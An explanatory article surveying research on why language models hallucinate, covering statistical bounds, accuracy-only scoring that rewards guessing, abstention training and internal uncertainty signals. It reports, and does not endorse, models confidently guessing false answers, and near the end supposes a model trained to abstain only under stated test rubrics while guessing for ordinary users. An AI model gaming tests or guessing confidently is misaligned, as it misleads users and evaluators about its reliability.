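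The correction for sample size allows for two effects of chance. The singleton rate may be an inaccurate estimate of how many facts are missing, and a model may happen to guess some missing facts correctly. To handle the guesses, Kalai and colleagues treat the missing answers as if they were picked at random after training, which they can do because the model has no information about them. Whatever the model does, its judgements on those questions will then be wrong half the time on average, and with many questions the actual share is unlikely to be far from half.

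The proof can guarantee only a low floor for one million examples, partly because its constants are loose. This does not mean that a model with less data hallucinates less. The Good-Turing part of the argument alone is accurate to about one percentage point at that size.

The 20 percent figure is an illustration, and neither paper measures the singleton rate of a real training corpus. The theorem also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data, where famous people appear often, so the error rate is likely to be higher for users who mostly ask about obscure people.

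Adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the minimum rate of false statements, because the theorem already allows for such text. A calibrated model abstains as often as the writers of its training text did, which depends on what those writers knew. An obituary writer knows the birthday and has no reason to express doubt, so a model that imitates obituaries also gives a date.

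### A test on small models

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the relationship by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They used film facts from the database IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and controlled the singleton rate by varying how often facts were repeated. They trained each model on 10,000 statements, had it generate 10,000 new ones, and counted a statement as a hallucination if it was not among the true facts.

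The hallucination rate rose almost in a straight line, from about 0 percent when no fact was a singleton to about 50 percent when every fact was. The theory predicts this rise, but the hallucination rate was only about half the singleton rate. That gap is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality strictly, because the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data.

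Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on made-up biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also tried to miscalibrate a model, since the bound implies that this could reduce hallucinations. In the last third of training, they showed the smallest T5 model 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns think the repetition made the model overconfident about some facts, so it generated low-confidence statements less often.

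The 40 percent should not be taken as a forecast for chatbots. With GPT-2, which is closer in design to the models behind ChatGPT, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, and repeating them early reduced them by only 8 to 10 percent. A model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. Still, the experiment gives a reason to question deduplication, the common practice of removing repeated passages from training data, because it can turn a fact that appeared several times into a singleton.

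The study appeared in *PNAS* in February 2026. Its listed reviewers, "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", are evidently Kalai and Vempala. They know the theory very well, but they had a stake in the result.

### Causes other than rare facts

The bound on judging applies to more than birthdays, because anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise also makes them hard to generate. One such cause is a model unsuited to the task. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of" to predict what follows. It therefore makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end in "her mind" and the second in "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it errs at least half the time on this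 pair, however much text it trains on.

DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets the right answer. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's errors come from how it approaches the task.

Errors in the training data are a more familiar cause. A base model trained on many repetitions of a conspiracy theory may well reproduce it. This is closer to repeating a falsehood than inventing one, and post-training reduces some of these errors.

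Questions unlike anything in the training data also cause mistakes. The preprint's example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Kalai and Vempala mention prompts that no true statement can complete, such as the start of a list of the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami".

Finally, some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If a user asks a chatbot to decrypt a securely encrypted message without supplying the key, no amount of training will enable it to do so, and "I don't know" is the right reply.

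### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that it should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Others claim that it is. The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), does not involve probabilities.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" assumes a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and it counts a model as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong. Its proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The proof numbers all the models and all possible questions, then sets the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.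 In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it, so it makes infinitely many errors.

The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It defines the "correct answers" so that they contradict the models' answers, and there is no evidence that facts such as birthdays or court decisions follow this pattern. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. The list doubles each time the strings get one letter longer, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than the list will fail once the strings are long enough. This failure is unlikely to mislead a user who asks for such a list.

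Xu and colleagues' definition allows only one correct answer per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. Under the usual definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination because it states nothing false. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that a useful model must eventually answer something outside its training data and will then be wrong in some possible world. Their main theorem does not cover models with access to external knowledge, such as a search engine or a database. Most chatbots people use today have such access.

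Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is the simple database program that abstains whenever it has no answer. Its δ is large, as the bound requires. They expect that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but a model can leave those unanswered. Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the view that hallucination can be fixed. Their counterexample is easy to check, though, and it shows that a system free of hallucinations can exist. It does not show how to build a useful one. Chatbots still guess after post-training, partly because developers score them in ways that reward guessing.

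Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply differently in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but point out that those inputs can be extremely rare. For example, users might ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth would then be wrong about infinitely many questions, but users would run into an error less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that when real chatbots hallucinate often, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not diagonalisation.

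This is a convincing reply to Xu and colleagues, but "enough" data may be far more than anyone has. The singleton result is about this shortage. Suzuki and colleagues set that result aside because they take it to be about training data that differ from the real world. This is a misreading, since Kalai and Vempala draw the training data and the new text from the same distribution.

Later papers often blur these arguments. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) describes researchers as divided over whether hallucination is correctable or inevitable. It sides with those who consider it inevitable and blames the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It cites Xu and colleagues in support, but their proof covers every computable model, not just transformers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reads Kalai and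 Vempala's bound as suggesting that better calibration alone cannot eliminate hallucination. This is true but understates the result, because the bound rises as calibration improves. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) more carefully separates the statistical and computability arguments, and weighs both against evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Neither proof rules out that a model could use such signals to decide when not to answer.

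### The trade-off between validity and breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) notes that a model never hallucinates if it outputs only "I am a language model". But such a model has no breadth, meaning it covers almost none of the valid things it could say. A separate line of theory examines how much breadth a model must give up to avoid false statements.

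This line of research began with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), which describes a game. An opponent secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection of candidates. The opponent then reveals its strings one by one, and after each one an algorithm has to produce a new string. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every collection whose candidates can be numbered, even an infinite one. This was surprising because identifying the opponent's language is impossible for most such collections. However, their algorithm succeeds by narrowing the range of strings it draws from over time, and it may end up using only a small part of the language.

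A simple example shows why. Suppose the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones, and the secret language is either all of them or all those from some unknown minimum upwards. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any it has seen will never make a mistake, but it will never name most of the negative numbers. To cover the whole language, it would have to determine whether there is a minimum. It cannot, because any finite set of examples is compatible with both possibilities.

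Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most lists of candidates, no algorithm in a large class that includes next-token predictors can achieve full breadth (covering everything valid) without sometimes producing something invalid, even with unlimited data. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended this result to all the formal definitions of breadth that earlier work had considered.

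A chatbot doesn't need full breadth, which would require it to be able to state every truth. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) showed that an algorithm can remain valid and still cover a fixed positive fraction of the language. Researchers are still studying how large that fraction can be, for instance in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026). These results describe what happens as the data grow without limit, so unlike the singleton bound, they don't give a hallucination rate for a model trained on a given amount of text.

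Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that their impossibility result does not apply when the algorithm receives invalid strings, labelled as invalid, along with valid ones. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for any list of candidates that can be numbered. In the example with whole numbers, the label on −50 as invalid shows that there is a minimum. Pretraining provides almost no such labels, but post-training ratings can supply them.

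## Why later training leaves models guessing: the scoring explanation, 2025 and 2026

In post-training, developers can reduce the false statements that pretraining leaves behind by showing a model examples of declining to answer and having raters mark false answers down. This works to some extent. After post-training, GPT-4 was much better at telling facts from popular misconceptions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Yet chatbots still guess, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers score them.

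### Confidence before and after post-training

The GPT-4 report contains an early sign of the problem. After post-training, the model was less well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were right. OpenAI measured this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by plotting the probability the model assigned to each of the options A to D against how often those options were right. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on multiple-choice exams on average, so GPT-4 had not lost knowledge.

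Newer work points to preference training, in which a model learns from people's preferences between pairs of replies, as the cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through preference training was not. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found the same pattern in four families of open models. Preference training raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average and left their accuracy almost unchanged.

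The bound on base models shows that a chatbot has to depart from calibration to stop hallucinating, for instance by abstaining more often than its training text does. These models became overconfident instead. Further fine-tuning can largely reverse this overconfidence, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 percentage points after preference training to 2. The model evidently still had usable information about its own reliability. Whether a chatbot uses such information to abstain depends on what its developer rewards.

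### Why a guess always pays under accuracy scoring

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model's best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.30 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, however unsure the model is.

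They also examined ten influential benchmarks, taken from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give credit only for success. On SWE-bench, for example, which tests models on repairing real software, a model that submits a failed patch scores the same as one that admits it found no solution. The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but one that does not help the user gets only 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may still score lower. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

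One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration as a secondary measure, but that doesn't solve the problem. A model that answered every question wrongly would be perfectly calibrated if it gave its confidence as 0 percent each time.

Benchmarks can affect a model even when it isn't trained on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and the version they release. Kalai and colleagues argue that this pressure sustains hallucination, but do not measure its effect. The effect is easier to test when the score is the training reward, as it often is in reinforcement learning. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report an earlier experiment with three open models. They trained some copies of each model with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, and others with a penalty for errors. They then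 tested all the copies under a score that penalises errors. The copies trained without a penalty scored 0.13 to 0.45 points lower per question, a gap that appeared for every model on both sets of questions.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Results for two OpenAI models show how accuracy can rank the less reliable model higher. Kalai and colleagues published the models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in September 2025. The 2026 *Nature* paper repeated the comparison, once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to guess when unsure.

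| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, plain questions | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2026, plain questions | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| 2026, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In 2025 the older o4-mini scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When it gave an answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for o4-mini.

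The instruction to guess reversed the accuracy ranking, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining, not from knowing less. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62 percent or so of the test's questions. Its right answers rose by 6 percentage points and its wrong ones by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, which shows that the model had chosen well when to abstain.

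### Penalties and thresholds

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when p is above a threshold t should set the penalty L at t/(1 − t). The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule in 1970.

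At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) The model that is 30 percent sure would now average 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points by guessing, so it scores higher by abstaining.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
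| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The *Nature* paper mostly uses another scale, on which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t. At the 75 percent threshold, guessing gives the unsure model an expected score of 0.30, while abstaining gives it a certain 0.75. The two scales are equivalent, since subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the other. At this threshold, 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3, and the expected 0.30 becomes −1.8.

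Penalties for wrong answers were common in research on hallucination before 2025, but testers usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluation, in which the question itself includes the scoring rule. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one, without having to infer how cautious the tester wants it to be.

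They also want developers to add these rules to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. A separate test does little good if every test buyers look at penalizes abstaining.

### Four leading models under an open rubric

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether open rubrics change what a developer would choose. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They compared each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

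On plain questions, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent, and the other models lost 3 to 13 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Under an open rubric, it improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 points.

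With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so the rule had some effect. But they still answered far too often. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always abstained. A negative score at the 75 percent threshold means that fewer than 75 percent of the answers a model gave were right.

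The experiment supports only the claim that models no longer lose points for a useful safeguard under open rubrics. It does not show that models hallucinate less after developers adopt these rubrics, because no developer had trained a model for that purpose.

### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon showed that a rise in abstention does not prove that a model is following the stated threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). With Kalai and colleagues' wording and a threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on an average of 20 percent of short factual questions. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91 percent.

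With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more often. Even when the question stated no scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4 to 54 percent.

The models were already abstaining on 93 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold, so they may have had little room to go higher. Moon therefore looked at four other open models that abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line in place. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

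The models might follow the rule if they knew how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asking whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. But when those two answered questions themselves, the threshold made little difference to how often they abstained.

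Open rubrics still work as a scoring method, because a model that ignores the threshold loses points. With Kalai and colleagues' wording, all 12 versions scored below zero at the 75 percent threshold. But the results suggest that stating the rule is not enough to make a small model cautious. They also make abstention rates hard to interpret. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. Leaderboards would also need to agree on exact wording, because a single line moved abstention by 71 percentage points.

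Moon did not test any leading commercial models, and the four in the *Nature* study did respond to the threshold, if too weakly.

### Training that rewards abstention

If instructions are not enough, developers can change the reward. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". When that reward is 0.3, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model is more than 65 percent likely to be right.

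This reward cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5 to 48 percent. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model became only slightly more useful. It became much more useful if wrong answers do much more harm than that. The same reward made the other model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

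Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach abstention to a model that almost never abstains. It works by sampling several replies, comparing their rewards and making the better ones more likely. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03 percent of cases before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce, and the reward had no effect on abstention. Training it first on examples of abstention solved this, but the best version answered only 35 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 46 percent before. Terven and colleagues point out a related problem: if every sampled reply attempts an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change.

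The opposite failure is a model that stops answering. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse" and attributes it to fixed rewards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it can happen. Part of a model's tendency to answer is common to all questions. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training weakens this common tendency, and the model stops answering easy questions too. It then produces hardly any right answers to learn from. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's corrective effect fades along with the reward signal.

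The researchers demonstrated the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94 percent of the time. The collapse did not occur in a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

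The collapse is not inevitable. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions that would cause it, and they acknowledge that other projects, including *TIAR* (2026), reduced hallucinations without it. Those projects used a mild penalty of 1, and their questions may have been easier for the models.

Several groups have proposed ways to make the training more stable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question. If the model has an estimated chance p of answering correctly, abstaining earns about 1 − p, so the model earns more by attempting questions it can probably answer and declining the others. A further adjustment corrects for abstaining too much or too little overall.

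Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. Their model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The confidence is scored as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70 percent of the time scores highest on average by reporting 0.7. The system applies a confidence threshold only when people use it, and withholds answers whose confidence falls below that threshold.

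This score needs a separate reward for right answers, because without one a model can earn the full score of 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. A model that has a 30 percent chance of being right and reports 0.3 averages only 0.79. With the extra reward, the small model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent.

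A developer can also leave the answering model alone and train a separate filter for its answers. Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. Their changes to the reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains across 12 training runs, but a filter trained to recognise right answers did better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it let through 31 percent of answers, of which 14.5 percent were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's own estimate of whether an answer was true, let through 20 percent, of which 23 percent were wrong. But on NQ-Open, another question set, 43 percent of the answers that passed the trained filter were wrong, and always abstaining would have scored higher. Moon had similar trouble using a filter on one set of questions after calibrating it on another. This is a serious weakness for a public chatbot, which gets questions of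 every kind.

Trained abstention can also depend on trivial changes in wording. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, the model answered only 1 percent of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93 percent.

All these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini's well-chosen abstentions suggest that a large laboratory can do better.

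### Whether users and vendors want "I don't know"

Wei Xing, who teaches at the University of Sheffield, doubts that companies will want to use any of this. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, Xing argues that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations. People like confident answers. If ChatGPT said it did not know even 30 percent of the time, users might soon leave, according to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a summary of Xing's essay. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* adds Xing's point that the changes could make chatbots much more expensive to run.

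Some methods do require more computation. The safeguard in the *Nature* study needs two answers and a comparison for every question, and a separate filter adds a step after each answer. A model that reports its confidence along with its answer would need less computation.

The prediction about users is harder to judge. An abstention rate of 30 percent is plausible for obscure facts, but people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails and explain well-known ideas, tasks that give a chatbot little reason to abstain. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5 is finally saying 'I don’t know'* suggests that people may trust a chatbot's other answers more if it sometimes admits ignorance, though some will see the admission as a fault. Preferences will also differ between customers, since a law firm that could be fined for citing invented cases has more reason to pay for abstention than someone settling an argument about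 a film.

A chatbot can also label its best guess as a guess, which would satisfy many of the users Xing has in mind. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstentions gives no credit for the label, and Kalai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their proposal.

Xing agrees with Kalai and colleagues that incentives keep models guessing, but test scoring is easier to change than what customers want. Open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, may not change how models answer ordinary users, who rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be for them. A company could train a model to abstain when a question includes a scoring rule and to guess the rest of the time. That model would do very well on the new tests, but its users would see as many false answers as before.

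## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing

Most of the factual questions in SimpleQA that GPT-5-mini declined to answer were ones it would have got wrong. Some part of its computation must therefore separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Researchers have looked for such a signal by asking models about their own answers and by examining the numbers a model computes to predict its next token.

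### Asking a model about its own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had base models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions. They then showed each model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was close to 50 percent for most answers, so it was of little use. With 20 solved examples, it became fairly well calibrated, and answers rated above 50 percent were right much more often than answers overall.

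The largest model was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", its accuracy fell and it chose that option too rarely. It could compare the other answers and still fail to recognize that all of them were wrong.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the model learned to predict two-thirds. They scored the predictions by AUROC, a common measure for detectors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

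The largest model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions. A predictor trained only on trivia did better on arithmetic, but it scored 0.606 on completing stories and 0.624 on school mathematics problems. Training on more kinds of task raised these scores to 0.853 and 0.752, although the training included none of the school problems.

A predictor can also do well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check whether this fully explained the predictions, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than it predicted the other's, so at least a small part of what it had learned was specific to the particular model.

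### Familiar names and missing facts

These experiments show that a model contains information about its own reliability, but not how that information affects an ordinary answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They used the copy to diagram which features strengthened or weakened others as the model processed a prompt. They then altered the same features in Claude itself to see whether its answers changed as the diagram predicted.

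Claude had no information about anyone named Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. The diagram traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, so declining to answer appears to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

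The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features while Claude processed the question about Batkin. Claude then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "basketball".

A model can hallucinate when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous and in Karpathy's field, but he did not write it. Claude abstained when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's less famous authors. Several familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude abstained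 there too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire". The three false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may have the same cause, since Kalai is also well known in his field, but nobody has traced those answers.

The Karpathy result is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but it does not show how many hallucinations it causes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their diagrams for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They also had to change the features far more than the features vary naturally. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Claude abstain, although on this account it might have. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and they leave open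 whether Claude has any deeper information about what it can recall or simply makes a plausible guess from how familiar the name is.

Open models had already given similar results. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model that separated familiar players, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the chat version decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about things it did not recognise, and could make it decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had identified these features in the base model, which suggests that models learn to recognise names in pretraining and to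 connect that recognition to declining in post-training.

### Why a signal to abstain can fail

Many questions have no good answer for reasons unrelated to names. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Some were unanswerable because they had no definite answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed a missing document.

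Nguyen and colleagues examined the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference means that the model is about to answer rather than abstain. The sign of the difference matched what the model did in 97.6 percent of cases.

The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. But on average the difference was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, meaning the models were about to answer them. This share ranged from 11 percent for Qwen 9B to 41 percent for Gemma 4B.

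To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part of the network. They trained the gates so that the network would favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They also pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards closed. The parts whose gates resisted, a median of 5.2 percent, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit.

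Parts of the model that favour answering tend to act early, and parts that favour abstaining tend to act late. Support for an answer grew through about the first 80 percent of the network, even when the model eventually abstained. The parts that favour abstaining were often too weak to reverse this. Amplifying them up to threefold cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but it also raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 percent. Even amplifying them a thousandfold left many false answers, whereas amplifying the answering parts to an extreme degree almost eliminated wrongful abstentions.

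The two labels are somewhat too simple. Removing the answering parts turned many more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, which is odd if those parts only push the model towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues found that they also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity and used it to decide whether to answer or abstain. The classifier was correct 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the models on their own, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. On two benchmarks it was not trained on, the average gain was 6.9 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the models contained usable information that they did not fully use.

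Like the Claude results, the study suggests that some parts of a model push towards answering while others push towards abstaining, and that the stronger push can be the wrong one. It does not confirm that abstaining is the default. In Claude, abstention seems to be active from the start until a familiar name suppresses it, while in the ten open models the push towards an answer builds first. The errors also differ. On the Karpathy question, Claude's features wrongly indicated a known answer, whereas in the open models the right signal was often present but too weak. Both accounts could be correct, since the models, questions and methods differed. Nguyen and colleagues also did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so their result may not extend to errors such as a wrong birthday or dissertation title.

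### Whether the signal is about truth

A signal inside a model can be very accurate and still have little effect on what the model writes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers separated the two perfectly. But when the researchers shifted those numbers in the direction that best separated real from invented, the model made up more answers. Shifting them in another direction, based on the words that usually open a cautious reply, reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent. Ferrando and colleagues had made the same model abstain almost every time, so the outcome depends heavily on which direction researchers choose and where they apply it.

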